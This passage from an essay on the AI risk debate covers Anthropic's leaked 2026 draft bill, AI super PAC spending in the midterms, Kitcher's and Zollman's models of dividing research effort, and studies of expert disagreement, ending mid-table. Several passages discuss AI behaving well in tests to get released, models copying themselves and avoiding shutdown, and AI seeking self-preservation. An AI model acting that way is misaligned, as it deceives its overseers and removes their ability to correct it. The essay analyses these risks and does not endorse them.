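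The charge of hypocrisy isn't proved, but it's harder for Anthropic to answer than Sacks's charge. A company can disprove the claim that it wants to crush startups by supporting exemptions for them, but to disprove the claim that it is making the race worse, it would have to know what would have happened if it had never existed.

### The leaked draft bill

On 16 October 2026, about five weeks after Coxon resigned, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The company confirmed the draft was genuine.

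The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, test the companies' models, and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The companies could pay these evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

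The test's death threshold is low, but the word "imminent" could make the test very hard to meet. If Hubinger's 10% risk over ten years were spread evenly, it would be about 1% a year, or more than 80 million expected deaths annually. Yet a judge could reasonably decide that something with a 1% chance of happening this year isn't imminent. The bill might therefore give the government no power to act on the danger that Anthropic's own staff describe. The payment rule is also weaker than it sounds, because an evaluator who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient even if no single payment depends on the result.

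Safety advocates reacted angrily. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported a description of them as "viscerally angry". Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, found that Anthropic, long seen as the safety-minded AI company, was on the defensive. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had already introduced. He thought the draft might even make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model, and that it read like "Anthropic's business interests winning out".

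Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft turned proposals the company had promoted for months into legal language, and that it didn't include everything Anthropic wants in law. He said some of Amodei's newer ideas weren't ready to be written as policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that nobody circulates a perfect bill, but says a draft like this sets the starting point for negotiations, so legislators are unlikely to end up with a strong bill if the safety-minded company opens with a weak one. Anthropic said it would revise the wording on state laws.

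The draft counts against Sacks's version of regulatory capture, because a company that wanted heavy rules to keep out competitors wouldn't write such light ones. He ought to like that the bill would cancel some state regulation, which he had complained about. But regulatory capture can also mean that a company gets weak rules for itself and uses them to displace stronger ones, and the draft fits that description fairly well. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would much prefer a government that can rarely block a product. The company may also have written what it guessed a Republican Congress would pass. It had publicly supported stricter ideas, so the draft is better evidence of a weak negotiating position or mixed motives than of a long-running plot.

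### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

Both sides also spent heavily on the November 2026 congressional elections, mostly through super PACs, campaign groups that can raise unlimited sums but can't coordinate with candidates. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) divides the spenders into three factions.

| Groups | Main backers | What they want | Results in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Light federal rules that override state laws | Lost all three competitive races that Gage lists |
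| Public First | Anthropic | Binding rules for the leading AI companies | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance, Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | To make the AI industry's money a liability for politicians | All 11 candidates they opposed lost |

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million, and most observers expected it to dominate. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each. Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife also gave $25 million, but he withdrew another $25 million after OpenAI staff objected, according to Hashim and Irwin. A spokesman for the investor Ron Conway said Conway regretted giving. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm.

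Gage counts $44.4 million in spending by groups that wanted regulation and $27.9 million by groups that opposed it. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a different tracker's total of $79 million across 68 seats. On either count this was a reversal, since safety campaigners had warned for a year that the industry would drown them out. The reversal also makes it harder for techno-optimists' critics to treat heavy spending as a sign of bad faith.

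Some of Public First's money went to people who wanted stricter laws than Anthropic had drafted, which complicates any attempt by Sacks to cite Anthropic's $40 million as further evidence of capture. Three days before Politico published the draft, news broke that Public First had given another $3 million to a group supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB-1047 and SB 53. Wiener, an unusually determined opponent of weak regulation, won with support that Anthropic had helped to fund.

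The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

The advertisements rarely explained what the two sides disagreed about. Leading the Future's best-known attacks on Bores concerned his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for US immigration enforcement, although a Palantir co-founder was one of the group's backers. In South Carolina the Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline". *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a count of more than 130 races in which Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. Campaigners who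 spend millions on persuading voters presumably test what works, so their choices suggest that extinction was not the most persuasive argument against the industry and that faster AI was not a persuasive argument for it.

Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes AI super PACs such as Leading the Future changing tactics in the face of opposition from both parties. Much of Leading the Future's late spending went to candidates in safe seats, including $200,000 for Nathaniel Moran, who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

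### What the election results can show

Andrews won in South Carolina even though groups linked to Leading the Future had spent $4.8 million on her opponent, Darline Graham. Public First called the night "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also thinks anger about data centres helped the Democrats win. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote.

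A candidate's party probably mattered much more than AI money. Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House, and Public First won with Democrats and mostly lost with Republicans while making the same case for regulation. In one Florida district, it backed the Republican, Leading the Future backed the Democrat, and the Democrat won. Gage gives a similar warning about the groups that beat all 11 of their targets, since most of those targets were Republicans in a terrible year for their party. The exit poll doesn't settle the matter, because voters often call an issue important when a pollster names it, even if it didn't change their vote.

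Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, agrees that AI doesn't seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But he expects the election result to decide AI policy, because Democrats with large majorities will need fewer compromises and members of Congress will be less afraid of the industry's money. He predicts that in the first few months of 2027 Congress will pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. President Trump would still have to sign it, and Hashim's reasons for thinking he might are mostly guesses about Trump's mood after a defeat.

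The clearest votes on AI were local ones, in which voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data centre capacity. Few of these campaigns were about extinction, but a shortage of data centres would slow AI whatever the voters' reasons. The bans might also just move construction elsewhere, and Elon Musk said after the results that data centres in space were "looking pretty appealing right now".

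## Whether a research field needs both optimists and alarmists

Clark wants everyone to be both optimistic about AI and afraid of it. In a popular saying, the two attitudes belong to different people, an optimist who invents the aeroplane and a pessimist who invents the parachute.

The saying is often attributed to George Bernard Shaw, who died in 1950, but he almost certainly didn't write it. O'Toole (2021), in *Optimists invent airplanes; pessimists invent parachutes*, traced the modern wording to the Chicago Tribune of 1 September 1967, which credited the humorist Gil Stern. Later printings collected in Popik's *The optimist invents the airplane and the pessimist invents the parachute* credit the novelist G. B. Stern, so the attribution may have shifted from Gil Stern to G. B. Stern and then to G. B. Shaw.

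O'Toole also found an earlier version of the idea, in different words, in a May 1939 issue of The Rotarian. W. H. H. MacKellar wrote there that optimism originated the steam boiler, that "it blew up", and that pessimism then added the safety valve. MacKellar also credited pessimism with the steam engine's governor, the railway air brake and the parachute.

Real inventors are harder to sort into MacKellar's optimists and pessimists. James Watt was both, since he fitted the governor to his own steam engines, and people who think everyone should combine hope with worry can cite him. George Westinghouse invented the air brake for trains that other people had built, so he is an example for people who think a community does better with specialists in each. The arguments for these two views have little in common.

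### Hope and worry in one person

In *Conditional Optimism*, the economist Paul Romer distinguishes complacent optimism from conditional optimism. He compares complacent optimists to a child who expects presents, and conditional optimists to a child who realises that she could build a treehouse if she found some wood and nails and talked her friends into helping. Steven Pinker borrowed the distinction in *Enlightenment Now*.

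Romer prefers the treehouse because of what economists have learned about progress. Over two centuries, the quantity of natural resources that people extracted each year grew by a factor of 100 to 1,000, yet prices showed no long-run tendency to rise. Progress came so easily that it seemed automatic, but it happened because people worked on better methods. People can also work on the wrong methods. For example, fossil fuels are too cheap because nobody pays for the harm their emissions do, and engineers keep finding ways to make them cheaper. Romer would start with a very low tax on greenhouse gases and commit to raising it, so that inventors look for ways to cut emissions long before the tax is high.

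Both camps in the AI debate could call themselves conditional optimists. Andreessen thinks AI will go well if governments don't obstruct it. Yudkowsky thinks it could go very well if someone first works out how to align it. Adopting Romer's conditional optimism wouldn't tell them who is right, but it might get each of them to state his condition clearly.

Romer also thinks pessimism backfires because it is more likely to produce denial, apathy and anger than action. His example is the Club of Rome, which warned in the 1970s that the world was running out of fossil fuel, when the real problem was having far too much. He suspects the warning's supporters were too eager to create a sense of urgency. This example is a good reason to check alarming forecasts carefully, but one bad forecast doesn't show that alarm makes people passive.

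An example from Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress, suggests the opposite. His essay *Why I'm a proud solutionist* describes a speech that the chemist William Crookes gave in September 1898. Crookes warned that the British Isles were at grave risk of running out of food, because the population was growing, farmland was limited, and the South American deposits that supplied nitrogen fertiliser were running out. He also urged chemists to find a way to take nitrogen from the air. Fifteen years later a German factory was doing so. Chemists had other reasons to work on the problem, so it's hard to say how much the speech helped, but it evidently didn't stop them from working on it.

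Crawford calls this attitude solutionism. He thinks optimists can be too quick to play down the problems of technology, while pessimists can be too reluctant to believe in solutions. In an extract on his newsletter, The Roots of Progress, he says people should be "neither optimists nor pessimists, but solutionists". He has since devoted a chapter to the idea in *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, and MIT Press plans to publish a revised version of the book.

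This is sensible advice for a problem like fertiliser, where chemists whose experiment failed could try another. It is less helpful when people disagree about whether a solution will arrive in time. A solutionist also has to choose which solution to work on, and people who reason well from the same evidence may all choose the same one.

### Why a field might want people who are probably wrong

The philosopher Philip Kitcher thinks agreement among scientists can be bad for science. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines that an experiment by the chemist Antoine Lavoisier in 1787 raises the probability that his new chemistry is correct from 49% to 51%. Perfectly rational chemists would all have held the old theory before the experiment, and would all drop it once they heard the result. Anyone managing the field would want some of them to switch more slowly, since the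 two theories are still almost equally likely to be true.

Kitcher thinks a field can benefit from stubborn people even when the evidence favors one side. In the 1920s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that the forces needed to move continents were impossibly large. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift anyway, and the theory turned out to be right.

To see how this works, suppose ten researchers are trying to solve a problem by a deadline. Exactly one of two approaches can work. Everyone agrees that there is a 70% chance it's approach A and a 30% chance it's approach B. If n people work on the right approach, they succeed with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ, so one person has a 20% chance and each further person adds a little less. If n people work on A and the rest on B, the chance that somebody solves the problem is

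0.7 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰⁻ⁿ)

| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 62% |
| 9 | 1 | 67% |
| 8 | 2 | 69% |
| 7 | 3 | 70% |
| 6 | 4 | 69% |
| 5 | 5 | 67% |
| 0 | 10 | 27% |

Seven and three is the best division. The tenth person on A would add only about 2 percentage points, because nine others are already doing the same work, while the first person on B adds 6. For success rates of this kind, Kitcher gives a general formula for the best number to put on A:

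n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Here N is the number of researchers, p₁ and p₂ are the chances that A and B are right, and k measures how much each person contributes. In the example k is 0.223, and the formula gives 6.9.

Dividing the field isn't always worthwhile. With ten researchers, nobody should work on B once A is more than about 88% likely to be right. But a larger field can justify work on less likely ideas, because more of its researchers would add almost nothing by working on A.

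Kitcher distinguishes believing a theory from pursuing it, so three people in the example could agree that B will probably fail but still work on it for the good of the field. In practice, few people want to spend a career on something they expect to fail. A field may therefore depend on people who overrate B, which is the best argument for having committed optimists and committed alarmists. Yudkowsky spent years warning about AI when hardly any AI researchers took the danger seriously. By Kitcher's reasoning, that was useful even if he turns out to be wrong, as long as he had a reasonable chance of being right.

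Kitcher thinks ambition can also spread researchers across approaches. If whoever solves the problem wins a prize, and everyone on the successful approach has an equal chance of getting it, people have a reason to leave a crowded approach. In the example, that incentive is slightly too weak, because each of ten people on A has a 6.2% chance of the prize and someone who left to work alone on B would have a 6% chance. If B were 35% likely to be right, two people would leave. Kitcher adds that one person moving alone may achieve too little to make the move worthwhile, and that a laboratory director might overcome this by moving a whole team.

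### Stubborn researchers who talk to each other

Kitcher's researchers don't learn from one another as they work. In "The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity" (2010), the philosopher Kevin Zollman used a simulation to study what happens when they do. His historical example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer looked at samples from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living in the stomach, and concluded that none could. He had used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. Three decades later Robin Warren and Barry Marshall argued that a bacterium causes most ulcers, and Marshall drank some of the bacteria to prove it. Zollman thinks the field might have found the answer sooner if fewer people had read or believed Palmer. The example is doubtful, because researchers had probably given up on the bacterial explanation before Palmer published,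 but the simulation doesn't depend on it.

In the simulation, a small group of researchers choose between two methods. One works 50% of the time and the other 49.9%, but they don't know this. In each round, every researcher picks the method that looks better to her and tries it 1,000 times. She then revises her estimates using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with. After 10,000 rounds, Zollman checks whether everyone has settled on the better method.

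If a run of bad luck makes the better method look worse and everyone abandons it, the group won't discover its mistake, because nobody is using the method and producing new results. Zollman found that this happened more often when all the researchers saw one another's results than when he arranged them in a circle and let each see only her two neighbours' results. In the circle, an unlucky run misleads only a few people. The others keep using the better method, and their neighbours can eventually see from the results that it works better and return to it.

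Stubbornness can protect a group in the same way. Zollman's researchers estimate a method's success rate as

(a + successes) / (a + b + trials)

where a and b act like successes and failures the researcher remembers from before the simulation began. Suppose two researchers both start with an estimate of 50% and then see 8 successes in 12 trials. If a and b are both 4, the new estimate is 12/20, or 60%. If they are both 44, it is 52/100, or 52%. The second researcher is more stubborn, but she still counts every result.

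Zollman made the researchers more stubborn by drawing a and b from a wider range. When the largest possible value was around 1,000, the circle was still more reliable than the fully connected group. They did about equally well at around 3,000, and beyond that the fully connected group was much better. Its members were too stubborn to abandon a good method after a little bad luck, but they saw enough results to agree eventually. Researchers in a circle saw too few results to change their minds, and many circles were still divided after 10,000 rounds.

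Zollman concluded that a field needs disagreement that lasts for a while and then ends. The review *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* applies this idea to teams in general and argues that many known ways of improving their decisions work by keeping different solutions under consideration for longer.

The advantage of poor communication is much less general than it first appeared. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran an earlier version of Zollman's simulation with many different settings, at least 10,000 times for each. In groups of ten, the circle's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better method worked 51% of the time and the other 50%. It disappeared when the better method worked 52.5% of the time. Ten researchers who each run 1,000 trials can measure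 a success rate to within about half a point, so they will rarely miss a difference of two and a half points, though they can easily miss one of a tenth of a point.

The circle's advantage also shrank in larger groups. With 100 researchers and methods that differed by only a tenth of a point, the circle always found the better method and the fully connected group found it 99.12% of the time. But the circle took 1,977 rounds on average, while the connected group took 20. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that limiting communication helps only when a field has few researchers, little data and options that are nearly equally good. Even then, they prefer stubborn researchers, or ones who deliberately keep trying both methods, to researchers who don't see all the evidence.

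The AI debate has plenty of stubborn people, so by these results it needs good communication, which it often lacks. If Andreessen ignores safety researchers' findings because he thinks the researchers "are paid to be doomers", he might as well never have heard the findings. An extinction-risk advocate who discounts every optimistic result because it came from an AI company makes the same mistake. Some people in the debate may also be campaigning for a fixed conclusion, unlike Zollman's researchers, who would all change their minds given enough evidence. Rosenstock and colleagues mention a related model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which biased agents try to sway everyone else. Better-connected groups did better in that model too.

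### Whether the models apply to AI

Alignment research has something like Kitcher's two approaches. Many safety researchers hope to improve on current techniques, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect those techniques to fail. It would be reckless for the whole field to bet on either view.

The case for dividing the field is stronger if time is short. In the example with ten researchers, dividing their effort raises the chance of success from 62% to 70% when they have time for only one attempt. If they have time to try A together and then, should it fail, spend just as long on B, their chance of success is already 89%, and the best possible division of their effort raises it only to 90%.

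But Kitcher assumes that people can recognise a correct answer. A chemist can check a proposed structure for a molecule without endangering anyone. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody can be sure that an alignment method works on a superintelligence until somebody has built one.

This assumption matters even more in Kitcher's second model, which compares backing one theory now with dividing the field until the question is settled. Suppose backing the right theory now gains 100 points and backing the wrong one loses 100. If the more likely theory has a 70% chance of being right, backing it is worth 70 − 30, or 40 points on average. Dividing the field might have a 60% chance of settling the question, and the answer might be worth 80 points because it comes later. Dividing would then be worth 48 points on average, so the field should divide. If the delay reduced the answer's value to 60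 points, dividing would be worth only 36, and backing the more likely theory now would be better.

Techno-optimists who worry about delay can therefore use the model too. But if backing the wrong theory cost 1,000 points, acting now would be worth 70 − 300, or −230, and dividing would be better however long it took. That gives extinction-risk advocates a strong argument for a pause. Both calculations depend on Kitcher's assumption that nature, "though not forthcoming, is also not hostile". He means that a false theory won't overcome all its problems and pass for a true one. An AI that behaves well in tests because it wants its developers to release it would be hostile in this sense.

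In the example with ten researchers, suppose that whenever A is wrong, there is a 50% chance that its supporters convince everyone it has worked and a company acts on it before the people on B can finish. With seven researchers on A and three on B, the field would succeed 63% of the time, hardly better than with all ten on A, and end in disaster 15% of the time. If the three people on B criticized A well enough to reduce the chance of a false success from 50% to 10%, the field would succeed 68% of the time and the risk of disaster would fall to 3%. Alarmists might be more useful for finding faults in the optimists' methods than for developing their own.

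Zollman's simulation also assumes that people survive their mistakes. A researcher who picks the worse method gets slightly fewer successes and then has thousands of rounds to do better. Suppose every round carried a one in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that ended the research. A group of 100 that needed 20 rounds to find the better method would have a 98% chance of lasting that long, while one that needed 1,977 rounds would have a 14% chance. In a dangerous field, it would be foolish to give up that much speed for a slightly better chance of being right. Trying both methods, which Rosenstock and colleagues recommend, would also be a terrible idea if one of them was to build a superintelligence and observe the result.

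An optimist can reply that the field is already making mistakes it can survive and learn from, such as the break-ins of summer 2026. If such failures are a good guide to what stronger systems will do, the models apply fairly well, and a mixture of optimists and alarmists should gradually find the right answer. The models can't show whether these failures are a good guide, because they are built on the assumption that mistakes are survivable.

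The models also apply much better to research than to decisions about what to build. Seven people can study one approach while three study another, but the world can't split a decision about building a superintelligence in the same way, because if one company builds it, everyone else is exposed to the same risk. The benefits of dividing labour are therefore a good reason to fund research that most experts consider unpromising, but a poor reason to let accelerationists develop AI as fast as they like to balance the people who want to stop.

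### Choosing an attitude

Masley (2026), in *Thinking about the future of AI shouldn’t feel like choosing options*, objects to judging the future by which attitude is appealing. Andy Masley, a writer in Washington, DC, describes himself as upbeat and fond of markets and technology. He is drawn to the view that AI will make the world very strange without endangering anyone, and when he walks past his local bookshop, AI risk feels shallow and unreal. He realised that he was choosing his beliefs, a bit of effective altruism and a bit of techno-optimism, according to "the type of guy" they would make him. He says the same impulses would have led him to play down the threat of the World Wars.

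Masley was a teacher when COVID arrived. About a week and a half before his school closed, when most of his colleagues were still laughing at the idea that it would, he told his students to take their things home every day. He had also gone to work after an anonymous threat of a school shooting, because such threats are nearly always false and he thought the drive was more dangerous. He based both decisions on the evidence, though the first sounded alarmist and the second optimistic.

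His objection is a problem for anyone who treats a balance of hope and fear as wise in itself. A balance can be as much a matter of taste as either extreme, and the truth needn't lie in the middle. A moderate amount of fear is far too much if the chance of extinction is one in a million, and too little if it's 90%.

Romer might answer that attitudes do affect the future, since a child who doesn't believe she can build a treehouse won't try. Attitudes do affect anything that depends on effort, including how many people work on alignment, but they don't affect whether a particular method would control a superintelligence.

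Kitcher's argument is less vulnerable to the objection because it is about what people work on. A researcher can think B has a 30% chance of being right and still spend her career on it, because seven other people are already working on A.

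## Three studies that measured the disagreement

People in the AI debate disagree about the odds, often by a factor of 100 or more, whereas Kitcher's researchers agree about the odds and differ only in what they work on. To find out why the two sides in the AI debate disagree, researchers have had them debate each other for two months, surveyed AI experts, and used language models to analyze what people said on a podcast.

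### Two months of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, a generalist with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Scott Alexander and other readers suspected that many participants had never properly considered the arguments about AI.

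The institute tested this suspicion in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results in 2024. The study recruited 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, including several safety researchers. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended some of the concerned group. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks, in which each had to summarise the other's view.

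The participants' estimates hardly changed. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussions contributed little even to that small convergence. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had started to respond to AI risk.

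The wording of the question explains little of the gap. The researchers counted a collapse as existential only if it lasted at least a million years, so an AI that killed 7 billion people wouldn't qualify if the survivors rebuilt. But when the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were still 1% and 32%.

In a survey at the end, each group described the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other group did, so misunderstanding wasn't the main cause of the disagreement either. The sceptics said that killing everyone is hard and that theory without real examples deserves little weight. The concerned group said that nobody has solved alignment and that competition makes companies careless. The study is good evidence that well-informed people can end up on either side, but weaker evidence about whether discussion could persuade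 people in general, because the researchers chose participants for their strong disagreement.

### Which events would change their minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their view of the larger dispute. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas, nearly all about events that might happen by 2030. For 33 of the most promising, the researchers asked each participant how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened. A good crux needs a reasonable chance of happening as well as a large effect.

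The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside a laboratory. METR, formerly ARC Evals, is a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The researchers illustrate the crux's effect with a typical pair, a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

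| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a finding by 2030 | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe, as they see it now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if an evaluator finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if no evaluator does | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The researchers combine the pair's forecasts of the finding into one probability of about 22%. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, so learning the answer would close only about 5% of their disagreement on average. The gap would narrow if 2030 arrived without a finding, because Yael would worry less. If an evaluator did find these abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more.

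The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake, raising their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. That would still be 24 percentage points below the median concerned participant's estimate.

Mathematically, sceptics can't expect to change their minds much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't also think there is a 20% chance of seeing evidence that would raise their estimate to 1%, because 20% of 1% is already 0.2%. The cruxes are therefore weak partly because the sceptics' estimates started so low, and their weakness doesn't show that the sceptics are stubborn.

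The two groups also wanted different evidence. If a panel chosen by the concerned group agreed that someone had found a theoretical solution to alignment, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. The sceptics cared more about technologies that could kill everyone and about real examples of AI seeking power. For each group, the most informative question about the years before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would lower theirs to 6%, and the median sceptic again wouldn't change their estimate. It's reasonable to follow people whose judgment you trust, but evidence that convinces one group's experts may then do very little to persuade the other group.

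At least one of the cruxes, whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, now looks settled. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. The sceptics had put the chance of AI solving such problems by 2030 at 20%, and the concerned group had put it at 10%. But neither group expected the result to change their estimates of the risk much. The median concerned participant expected to put the risk at 20% if AI solved such problems and about 24% if it didn't. The sceptics' figures were 0.12% and 0.10%.

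The METR question still appears to be open, because it requires an evaluator to find all three abilities. The models in the break-ins of summer 2026 acquired resources, but Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight in its four cases. The sceptics said that real demonstrations would change their views more than theory would, so the break-ins should interest them.

### What they expect after 2100

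At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction, AI halving the human population, and AI making life so bad that people rated their own lives below 4 out of 10 on average.

| Period | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
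| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| The whole thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the periods don't add up exactly.)

The groups nearly agree about the total risk but disagree about when the trouble will come. Both also expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant intellectual work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among sceptics and 88% among concerned participants. The sceptics thought that many important tasks would still need people, and that robots and businesses would take a long time to catch up. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450, while three of the 11 sceptics said never.

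The similar totals deserve caution because the groups may have different disasters in mind, and nobody has a track record of forecasting events centuries ahead. Still, a sceptic who expects serious trouble by 2300 has good reason to support safety research, though less reason to hurry.

### A survey of AI experts

Rosenberg and colleagues studied a few people closely. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed more people but asked for much less of their time. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Only 9%, or about ten people, were safety researchers.

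Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and Field found that certain answers tended to go together. People who saw AI as a controllable tool agreed that it would have no goals of its own, that its catastrophic risks are overstated, and that people can always turn it off if it misbehaves. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

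These clusters of beliefs don't divide the respondents neatly into two camps. Field linked two beliefs if the correlation between them was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many people also held views from both clusters: 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% agreed with both. It is sensible to think that a danger is real but exaggerated, and dividing people into two camps leaves that position out.

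Field also asked respondents how well they knew ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the argument that a LessWrong commenter accused Pinker of ignoring. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard the name. Field's abstract understates awareness by saying that 21% "had heard of" it. Only 8% were similarly familiar with coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

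People who knew more about safety were somewhat more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of everyone else. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

The survey is weak evidence for that suggestion. About 26 respondents were familiar with scalable oversight, so 15% of them is only about four people. Some of the 26 were presumably safety researchers, who need to know the term for their work, and people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts, including an explanation of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell and an ordinary news article, and couldn't show that any of the texts changed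 their views. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration are stronger evidence against the suggestion, since most of them spent weeks learning the arguments and still put the risk near 0.1%.

Lack of knowledge could be a problem on both sides, because the safety researchers knew slightly less than the others about standard machine learning. A sceptic could say that these researchers would worry less if they had built more systems.

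The sample has other weaknesses. Nine in ten people Field emailed didn't reply, and those who did may have been unusually interested in safety. Most of the safety researchers came from the same Cambridge fellowship programme that supported Field's work. The survey is therefore a better guide to which beliefs go together than to how many AI experts hold them.

### Sorting a podcast's arguments by type of premise

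People don't always know why they disagree, so it can help to examine what they say when nobody is asking them for a probability. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analyses nearly 500 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast features long interviews with many AI researchers and executives. The researchers first posted their analysis in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026.

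They used language models to summarise what each guest said about the effects of AI, pick out every conclusion, and list the premises behind it. A model from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic each did all of these tasks separately. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then compared their answers with the source and produced a final version. The models sorted the premises into five types.

| Type | What the premise claims | Example from a guest |
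|---|---|---|
| Factual | Something is or was true | Countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough |
| Forecast | Something will happen | AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves |
| Causal | One thing leads to another | A personal AI assistant will block attempts to manipulate its owner |
| Definitional | Something counts as something else | Controlling superintelligence forever means building a perpetual safety machine |
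| Evaluative | Something is good or bad | Real human interaction is preferable to AI company |

The models also added premises that guests had left unsaid, and 76% of the conclusions needed at least one. For example, people who argue that AI should slow down because it might kill everyone rarely add that extinction would be bad. Guests left 43% of their evaluative premises unsaid but only 9% of their factual ones.

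Of the 1,943 conclusions that the models found, 209 concerned extinction risk. The models classed 87 of these as optimistic, 106 as pessimistic and 16 as neutral. They then paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one from a different guest and assessed whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions. The conclusions were incompatible in 82% of the 9,182 pairs about extinction, 37% of those about jobs and 26% of those about human relationships. Optimists and pessimists about AI companions often do not contradict each other, since a chatbot could comfort a lonely widower and still be bad for teenagers.

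For each pair that conflicted, the models searched for the premises that clashed. They labeled a disagreement a root if it would remain even after the two people settled their other differences. The researchers then compared the types of root disagreement with the types of premise that people used.

| Type | Extinction: share of root disagreements | Extinction: share of premises | Jobs: share of root disagreements | Jobs: share of premises |
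|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40% | 29% | 38% | 29% |
| Forecast | 26% | 11% | 48% | 19% |
| Factual | 19% | 39% | 8% | 34% |
| Evaluative | 11% | 17% | 7% | 16% |

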